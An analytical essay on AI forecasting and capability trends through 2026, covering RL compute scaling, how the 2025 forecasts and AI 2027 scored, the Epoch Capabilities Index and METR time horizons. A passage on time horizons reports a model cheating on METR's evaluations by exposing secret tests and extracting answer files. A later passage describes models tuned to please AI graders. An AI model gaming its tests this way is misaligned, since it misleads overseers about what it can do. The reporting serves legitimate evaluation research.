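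Shen and colleagues also used their fitted law to calculate the best way to divide a budget. The best share for RL rose with the budget, from about 20% of all compute for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million. In other words, RL compute should grow from a quarter of pretraining compute to about two fifths. (They counted arithmetic operations. In chip time, RL's share would probably be higher.)

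Ord's 5.5-fold increase in cost assumes that a developer multiplies RL compute by ten and leaves pretraining unchanged, but in the chess experiments a developer with that much more money would do better to spend a good part of it on pretraining. If large language models behave similarly, each increase will improve performance somewhat more than the o1 charts suggest. RL compute would also grow only slightly faster than the total budget once it has caught up, much as Josh You forecast in May 2025. The largest model in these experiments had only a billion parameters, however, so applying the results to large language models is a long extrapolation.

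## How the forecasts for 2025 scored

Two sets of predictions about AI progress in 2025 included numbers and deadlines. AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter about AI, ran a public forecasting survey around the time OpenAI announced o3. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027.

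Both sets of predictions concern the gain per year, so they can't settle the dispute over the return on RL compute.

### The AI Digest survey

The survey had 421 respondents, according to an analysis that Epoch AI wrote with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. AI Digest recruited most of them through X and its newsletter. Of the respondents, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less.

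Half of the forecasters thought that by 2030 someone would develop machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% thought this would happen by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad result, such as human extinction. Such views could lead them to overestimate a single year's progress.

Five questions each covered the best score at the end of 2025 on one benchmark: SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath, RE-Bench, Cybench, or OSWorld. RE-Bench, from METR, has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 matches the performance of the code supplied at the start, and 1 matches that of human experts. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking contests, and OSWorld has 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

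| Test | Best score before o3 | Best score after o3's announcement | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of the forecast gain achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

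The last column divides the actual gain by the forecast gain, both measured from the score after o3's announcement. The respondents were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on an outcome of 66.3%, but the forecast was 12.6 points below the corrected figure, a bigger miss than on SWE-bench Verified.

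Some of these outcomes are less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, though Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web, so the 24.5% and 72.6% scores come from partly different tests.

Epoch AI looked for the cause of the Cybench miss in explanations from a few dozen respondents. Some had said only that the tasks were hard, without extrapolating the trend in scores. Many had expected developers to withhold high scores, because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. But Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company ran.

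About a third of the respondents to each benchmark question also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The outcome fell within 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 76.5% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The ranges were well calibrated on the whole, though five related outcomes from a single year are not much evidence.

### Why the starting score matters

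OpenAI announced o3 while AI Digest's survey was open. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 413 ranked forecasters, 138 who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. The first group didn't know that o3 would raise the best score on SWE-bench Verified by almost 17 points.

The median respondent's forecast for SWE-bench was 33 points above the older score of 55%, and models gained 25.9 points, or 78% of the forecast gain. The same forecast was 16.3 points above o3's score of 71.7%, and models gained 9.2 points from there, or 56% of the forecast gain. The 56% figure better measures progress during 2025, because the 78% figure also counts the rise from 55% to 71.7%, which happened before the year began.

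The choice of starting score hardly matters for FrontierMath, because the median forecast was almost exactly right. Models achieved 102% of the forecast gain measured from the old starting score and 104% measured from the new one. The median was right partly by luck, because pooling people who answered before o3 with those who answered afterwards cancelled much of the error. The first group's median was around 30% below the eventual score, and the second group's was around 10% above it.

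Epoch AI's analyst thinks the later group read slightly too much into o3, and he made a similar mistake himself. In May 2025 he expected the best FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, because he thought models would soon solve most of the undergraduate and graduate problems, which made up about three quarters of the benchmark. But models did not solve the problems in order of difficulty, partly because they can guess the answers to some hard ones from an informal argument. The later forecasters had also started from OpenAI's own result for o3, which was higher than any Epoch AI measured for the released model, but the forecasts were scored on Epoch AI's tests.

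AI Digest updated the SWE-bench reference scores in its survey several weeks after opening it, and some respondents still reasoned from the old score of 55%. That should have lowered their forecasts, but the median forecast was still too high.

### AI 2027 and its 65%

AI 2027 included many numbers so that people could check its scenario later. According to a footnote in the original version, the scenario ran somewhat faster than most of its authors expected, so a year of slower progress than it described is not quite the same as a failed forecast.

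In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the pace of progress in each predicted quantity with the AI 2027 scenario's schedule. A pace of 1 means that progress kept to the schedule, and 0.5 means that it went half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. At that rate, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places within 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

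The overall figure is 58 to 66% when averaged over categories of prediction, but averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred categories because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about compute, which they thought deserved less weight. That choice is reasonable, and it made their own scenario look worse. Still, the difference between 65% and 75% doesn't mean much.

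The individual grades varied a great deal:

- The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The authors took Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% as the actual best, which is 2.5 of the predicted 13 points.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025 in the scenario. OpenAI's reached that level by October.
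- Total compute grew roughly on schedule, but the authors doubted that anyone had carried out a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's.
- AI sped up AI research by less than the scenario said. The main reason was that the authors had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping in early 2025, when the scenario begins.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside tally, was more favorable. It found in the autumn of 2025 that progress was about a month behind the scenario, with essentially every prediction for August fulfilled by the end of September. It counted a SWE-bench score of 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which presumably involved extra inference compute and is higher than the score that settled the AI Digest question at the end of the year. Against the 82%, the scenario's 85% was three points too high and a few months too early, rather than more than ten points too high.

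### Two curves for the time horizon

Progress on METR's time horizon at 80% success was 1.04 times as fast as in one version of the AI 2027 forecast and 0.66 times as fast as in another.

The difference goes back to a mistake in a graph. When the authors published AI 2027, they also shared a chart of time horizons that people took to be the output of their forecasting model. They had in fact drawn the curve with a simpler formula, in which each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, then

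time for n doublings = d × (1 − 0.85ⁿ) / 0.15.

With a first doubling of four months (chosen here for illustration), five doublings take just under 15 months, compared with 20 if every doubling took four months. The curve reaches infinity after about 27 months. The authors chose the curve to reach a superhuman coder at about the right date for the story.

A critic later compared the chart with runs of the model. Hardly any of the runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, the scenario's date, looked like the published curve, and a typical one was lower in 2025. The authors accepted the criticism, said they had run out of time to plot a real run, and paid the critic $500.

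The 0.66 comes from comparing METR's measurements with the published curve, and the 1.04 from comparing them with a typical run of the model. The second is the fairer grade for the model, but anyone who judged AI 2027 by its chart in April 2025 was looking at the published curve. The authors add that their newer model would have given a grade between the two.

Matching the typical run in 2025 is also a fairly easy test. A run that stays below the published curve but still reaches a superhuman coder on the same date has to climb more steeply later, when AI systems are supposed to be speeding up the research. That steeper climb had not begun by the end of 2025.

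Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons measure performance on well-defined tasks that a program can grade. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. The length of tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This doesn't change the grades for 2025, which were about METR's measure, but it limits how much a good grade shows about AI's performance in practical work.

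### The grade during 2026

The authors became less confident of early breakthroughs during 2025, then more confident again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

The overall grade also rose in August, from 65%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put progress at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. But they had dropped old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss, one of the worst results in the first grading, no longer counted. Progress may well have sped up in 2026, but the higher grade is poor evidence of it.

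The latest revision uses a different measure. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. As recently as August they had rated a closely related quantity, the boost that AI gives to software research, as the furthest behind schedule of their main measures of progress.

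Such a large swing in three months suggests that nobody can measure this speed-up well yet. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Outsiders also can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. The estimate is about research speed in late 2026, so it doesn't change the misses of 2025.

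### The SWE-bench miss

Both the survey and AI 2027 overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents had given sensible reasons for a high forecast: programming problems with unit tests suit RL, developers tune their models for this benchmark in particular, and scores on many benchmarks rise quickly once they reach the middle of the range.

Epoch AI doubted the simplest explanation for the shortfall, that some of the problems were faulty. Other analyses had estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty, which would still allow scores of at least 90%. In Epoch AI's own tests, at least one model had solved 87% of the problems. The analyst was slightly puzzled and suggested that the shortfall might even be due to chance.

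In February 2026 OpenAI reported more faults after auditing 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed to solve. It concluded that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If models could never pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a forecast of 88% could not have come true.

That maximum can't be strict. Epoch AI's 87% means that models sometimes pass even the faulty tests, and later models have scored higher than the 80.9% of 2025. A model might pass a faulty test by happening to write its fix in the form the test requires, or by reproducing the original fix from its training data, since OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Epoch AI's 87% pools the successes of many models, so no single model should be expected to match it.

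The audit explains much more of the survey's miss than of AI 2027's. Taking 83.6% as a rough maximum, the two compare as follows.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Part of the miss above 83.6% | Part below 83.6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Digest survey, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 4.4 points | 2.7 points |
| AI 2027, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 1.4 points | 9.1 points |

Most of the gap between the survey's forecast and the actual score falls in a range where faulty tests made further gains very difficult. In mid-2025, however, models still had about nine points to gain on problems without known faults, and they gained most of those by December. AI 2027 was too early, though some of the delay could be due to the test, because the last sound problems left to solve in a benchmark tend to be the hardest.

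The miss still counts against the forecasts, because anyone predicting a published score has to allow for faulty questions, especially near the top of the scale. The miss is much weaker evidence that models' programming ability grew more slowly than expected. On RE-Bench and Cybench, which also involve a lot of programming, models matched or beat the survey's forecasts in the same year.

### Individual forecasters and expert panels

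Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third in the AI Digest survey. She graded her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had registered that forecast on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3's much higher score.

Staff of the AI Futures Project also did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st, which made him 8th among those who had answered before o3. They beat most respondents on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast. Their worst benchmark results came from expecting too much: Vollmer on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo on RE-Bench. (Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, chose the scoring method and decided the outcomes, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard.)

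Respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence after 2030 predicted the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it sooner. They scored slightly better on average, by a margin that could easily be chance. AI Futures Project notes that the respondents' accuracy on benchmarks would "naively" put the world on track for human-level machine intelligence in 2030. But one year of benchmark forecasts evidently can't show whether the group is right that transformative AI is close, since people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about how much those scores matter.

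The Forecasting Research Institute consults a more conventional group of experts. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys AI specialists, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence as 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The definition differs from AI Digest's, but these experts are clearly more cautious.

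On some benchmarks the experts were too cautious. The institute has said that, judging by recent scores, its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. AI Digest's respondents, who were self-selected and mostly junior, therefore seem to have had a better sense of how fast scores would rise in 2025, but the two groups can't be compared directly because they answered different questions.

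### Revenue, risk and public concern

The median respondent in the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Measured in the same way as the benchmarks, actual revenue growth was 227% of forecast growth, a bigger miss than on any capability score. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the outcome. Cotra's forecast of about $17 billion was only slightly closer than the median.

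AI Digest was partly to blame for the low revenue forecasts. It gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which was still far too low.

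Even the forecasters who expected more from AI than almost anyone else underestimated how much customers would pay for it. Revenue growth doesn't measure capability directly, since a company can also earn more by finding more users or charging for longer answers. But it is weak evidence against Toby Ord's doubt that businesses would pay far more for reasoning models, and against the suspicion that the gains of 2025 existed only on tests.

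Respondents, however, overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity and 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously. Both ratings rose to medium. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats also rose, from medium to high, which the median respondent had given only a 30% chance. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of weapon, but OpenAI's definition also covered helping people with basic scientific training to make known ones.

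## Whether progress slowed in 2026

Josh You expected RL compute to catch up with total training compute by about May 2026, after which progress might slow. Epoch AI then moved the expected date to autumn 2026 or a little later. The main indexes of AI capability showed no slowdown in 2026, but this doesn't settle whether the forecast was right, because outsiders still don't know whether RL compute has caught up.

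### RL budgets in 2026

No company has published total or RL training compute for any of the leading closed models of 2026. Outsiders have guessed that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, was trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP, based on the number of chips Anthropic seems to have. That is twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and roughly on the long-run trend for the largest training runs. The guess covers the whole run and can't be divided into pretraining and RL.

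Four METR researchers worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to its data on pretraining, RL and training compute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes two of METR's findings. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason Anthropic's models had improved faster. It also saw no sign that compute, data or algorithms would slow Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about these limits several times and was not confident in this conclusion.

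Neither finding shows whether RL had caught up, because total compute could have grown at its usual rate while RL's share of it levelled off. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the key evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this evidence could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

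GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, scores 167 on the ECI. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.7 in December 2025, so the record rose by 12.3 points in just under nine months, or about 17 points a year. Another edition of the table lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 152, which would put the rate closer to 21. The rate from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra is 16 points a year.

Epoch AI's straight-line fit to the record since September 2024 rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. These rates allow a rough test of the predicted slowdown. The test assumes that growing RL compute accounts for the whole 8-point difference, and that each tenfold increase always adds the same number of points. On these assumptions, RL's contribution falls by four fifths, to 1.6 points a year, once RL compute catches up, and the index should then rise by 7.6 points a year.

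| When RL compute caught up | Expected record on 3 September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 160.2 |
| March 2026 | 161.8 |
| August 2026 | 164.5 |
| Not yet | 164.9 |
| Actual record | 167 |

The actual score is 5 to 7 points above the score expected if RL had caught up by March 2026 and nothing had made up for it. That gap is larger than the usual uncertainty in a single score; Epoch AI's range for o3, for example, is 145.3 to 148.5. But if RL caught up in August, the expected score is almost the same as if it hadn't caught up at all. The two expected scores diverge by only 6.4 points a year, so telling them apart would take about six months of later releases. On Epoch AI's revised schedule, a slowdown can't show up in the index before the spring of 2027.

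The test also overstates RL's contribution, because some of the extra 8 points must come from longer answers. Epoch AI estimates that the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1. That date may be a few months off, but if it is right, something other than reasoning models started the acceleration. If RL contributed less, the slowdown would also be smaller and even harder to detect.

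OpenAI's own tracking roughly matches Epoch AI's. Frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

Release decisions also affected measured progress in 2026, because an index of public models can flatten for a few months while a company holds back a better one. OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

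### Anthropic's acceleration

Anthropic's progress appears to have sped up. Its own version of the index, the AECI, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, so the earlier trend was about 15.

The estimate includes unreleased models. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got 1.9 after adding newer internal models. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. dprkay prefers to combine a jump when Anthropic moved to the larger Mythos model with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, which fits the data quite well. If part of the gain was a one-time jump from a larger model, 1.9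 would overstate the pace to expect next year.

Anthropic could also improve faster than the frontier because it was catching up. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 points below GPT-5.2 Pro on Epoch AI's index. A company gaining 29 points a year would close that gap in less than five months while the record rose by 16 points a year. Naam makes this objection and cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. But catching up can't explain an advance that continues after Anthropic reaches the frontier, and by the summer of 2026 the company was close to it.

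METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. If the two indexes have similar scales, that is about 11 of the extra 14 points a year. By the calculation above, a slowdown in RL would have reduced progress by about 6.4 points a year. RL progress could therefore have slowed at Anthropic, with the gains from using AI in research hiding the slowdown.

METR treated the 80% figure with caution. In informal polls, the company's staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight because they took little effort and because a speedup for one person does not mean an equal speedup for the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may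 have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look faster by comparison.

### Time horizons beyond 16 hours

METR measured a 50% time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. It measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, which it tested in March. The horizon therefore grew at least 4.5-fold in seven months, doubling every 14 weeks or faster. This was faster than in 2025, though METR corrected its method in March, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

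METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Cheating made later measurements even less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted the source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such attempts as successes, counted them as failures or left them out.

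METR (2026) used five separate tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 in September. One was a budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and in another, the model had to judge conceptual arguments. These tasks help assess a particular model, but they don't add points to the old curve.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known, although some of its times come from one or two people and others are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could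 still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. METR would then have underestimated the length of those tasks, and the horizon would have grown faster than its chart shows.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update, which used much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The earlier chart had shown a doubling about every four months.

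### Puzzles and mathematics

Scores on the hardest puzzle and mathematics tests rose so fast in 2026 that two of the tests have little room left to measure further improvement. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, in March, the best model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and manages what it remembers.

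The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, while the 99.9% comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed. Only the lower figure is suitable for measuring progress since July, and it still amounts to a doubling in six weeks. Astra scored 37 points higher with the second harness, which is a reason for caution about all such comparisons. With that harness, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did on average, so it wasn't solving the games by trying everything.

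On FrontierMath's Tier 4, the group of problems closest to research, the best model scored about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, after Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The corrections can't account for most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 answers had been wrong, and the best model of 2025 had solved every one of those problems, it would have scored under 50%. Epoch AI now considers Tier 4 saturated, so the tier can't show whether progress slows from here.

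Progress in mathematics also exceeded an informed forecaster's expectations. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five tasks an 80% chance and five harder ones a 20% chance. She scored the predictions in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026). By then, several AI systems had earned full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, whereas every model had failed the hardest problem the year before. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-verified proofs. That nearly met her 20% prediction of a paper in a top journal, but she wasn't sure the agents could write up the work well enough.

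Given Cotra's probabilities, the expected number of milestones met by the end of December was five out of ten. She counted two as clearly met by mid-August, a simple computer game made from a short prompt as probably met, and the mathematics paper as met in spirit. She thought the milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She also noted that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which suits AI systems.

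### Judgement, logistics and learning from experience

Cotra's predictions about AI organising events were less accurate. She had given an 80% chance to an AI arranging a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, from invitations to cake, but by August she had found no clear case of it. She had given a low chance to an AI planning a whole wedding, and she described that forecast as "very clearly far from falsified". She thought people would pay for such a service, so its absence is probably evidence that the models are not reliable enough to provide it.

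METR's November update reported similar weaknesses in research. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, and reported that they struggled. GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, did very well at learning unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3, so the EBR-bench result may already be out of date.

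These results fit the sceptics' view from early 2025 that RL would mostly improve work that a program can check. But most are single measurements. A low score on judgement in November shows only the level at that time, and measuring how fast it is changing would require a second score from the same test.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides the best series of measurements for practical work, the share of the company's own research tasks that agents completed without help.

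| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success at the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. Naam, who sees slower progress in the same company's data, looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He estimates this at about 16 minutes in the latest figures, after adjusting upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He estimates about 9 minutes for Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

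The two readings are compatible. The calculation below assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line with each doubling of task length, which is close to what METR assumes, and uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two groups. Each doubling lowered the log-odds by 0.69 in March, but by only 0.46 in October. Extending those lines gives the following horizons.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
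| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At 50%, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests. At 80%, it hardly moved. Agents became much better at long tasks but still failed often at short ones. (The 80% row extends the lines far below the tasks they are based on, so the exact minutes mean little.)

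Horizons predicted from the ECI are 33 times as long as those Naam finds for OpenAI and 41 times as long as those he finds for Google. One partial explanation is that METR times generally skilled programmers, while OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own work, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would reduce the unexplained gap to a factor of three or four.

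Success also varied by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Researchers may also have given models harder tasks as the models improved, which would make progress look slower than it was.

### Amodei's forecast about code

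Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest, and essentially all of it by March 2026. He was wrong even about his own company, the most favourable case. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, eight months after the deadline for 90% and two months after the deadline for essentially all code. Some teams may have passed 90% earlier, but Anthropic is very unlikely to have reported "over 80%" for the whole company if the figure had been above 90%.

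He was much closer on the direction and size of the change. Before February 2025, Claude had written only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code. The share was presumably lower across the whole software industry, where many firms adopted AI later, so the forecast missed by more if it meant the whole industry.

### Why the index kept rising

The simplest explanation is that RL compute had not yet caught up with pretraining compute. The 2025 estimates allowed for it to catch up as late as 2028, and xAI, which claimed to have used as much compute for RL as for pretraining in Grok 4, may have been ahead of its rivals. Nothing published in 2026 supports or contradicts this explanation. A developer could settle the question for its own models by publishing the share of chip time that went to RL in each of its last few models.

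There is more evidence for better methods. Epoch AI noted in its reply to Ord that developers had put much of their effort since o3 into extending RL beyond mathematics and code. An index that combines many benchmarks would rise as developers applied RL to each new field, even if no field received more compute than mathematics already had. METR's finding about Anthropic also supports this explanation, because progress there sped up without faster growth in compute. To measure the effect of better methods directly, a developer would have to train copies of the same base model with 2025 and 2026 methods, using equal compute for each.

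Part of the improvement in methods probably comes from AI doing more of the research work. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5 earlier. But OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and those who worked on post-training and safety credited people with all of them. The agents seem to have supplied labour more than direction. Labour matters a great deal in RL, where somebody has to build and check the training tasks.

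Larger base models are a good candidate explanation for at least one step. Anthropic's Mythos belongs to a new tier above Opus, and the AECI rose when it appeared. Experiments on small models also suggest that better pretraining increases the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. If size were the main cause, Anthropic's smaller models should have improved at the old rate while the largest jumped. dprkay attempted this comparison by charting only Opus models, but Anthropic may train its smaller models on the output of its larger ones, in which case the smaller models would also benefit.

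More inference compute explains less of the rise in scores than one might expect. Models in late 2025 needed far fewer tokens than their predecessors to reach the same FrontierMath score. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reports that OpenAI's new models reached a given score at a dramatically lower price than Anthropic's on most of OpenAI's launch charts, though OpenAI chose the charts. Inference compute still determines which model ranks first. On one independent index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led at its maximum setting and tied with its rivals at the setting below. Developers can also spend heavily on inference where the work is valuable. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, up 62% in a month. Tracking scores at a fixed number of tokens or a fixed price would show how much of the rise remains without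 extra inference spending.

The suspicion that developers train for the tests is harder to dismiss. GPT-6.2 Astra did very well on benchmarks, yet thezvi found that most users' feedback was negative. He said the model solves extremely hard problems and is good at pleasing an AI grader, but misunderstands what the user wants. Altman conceded that OpenAI still had to make its models nicer to work with. The cheating in METR's tests and the large gap between METR's time horizons and OpenAI's internal ones are also consistent with training for the tests.

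But OpenAI's agents doubled their success over the same months on two-to-four-hour research tasks that were part of its staff's work. Training for public benchmarks alone would not have done that, though it could explain why the index rises faster than usefulness. The best check would be a set of private tasks, written after the models finished training and graded by people who do the work for a living.
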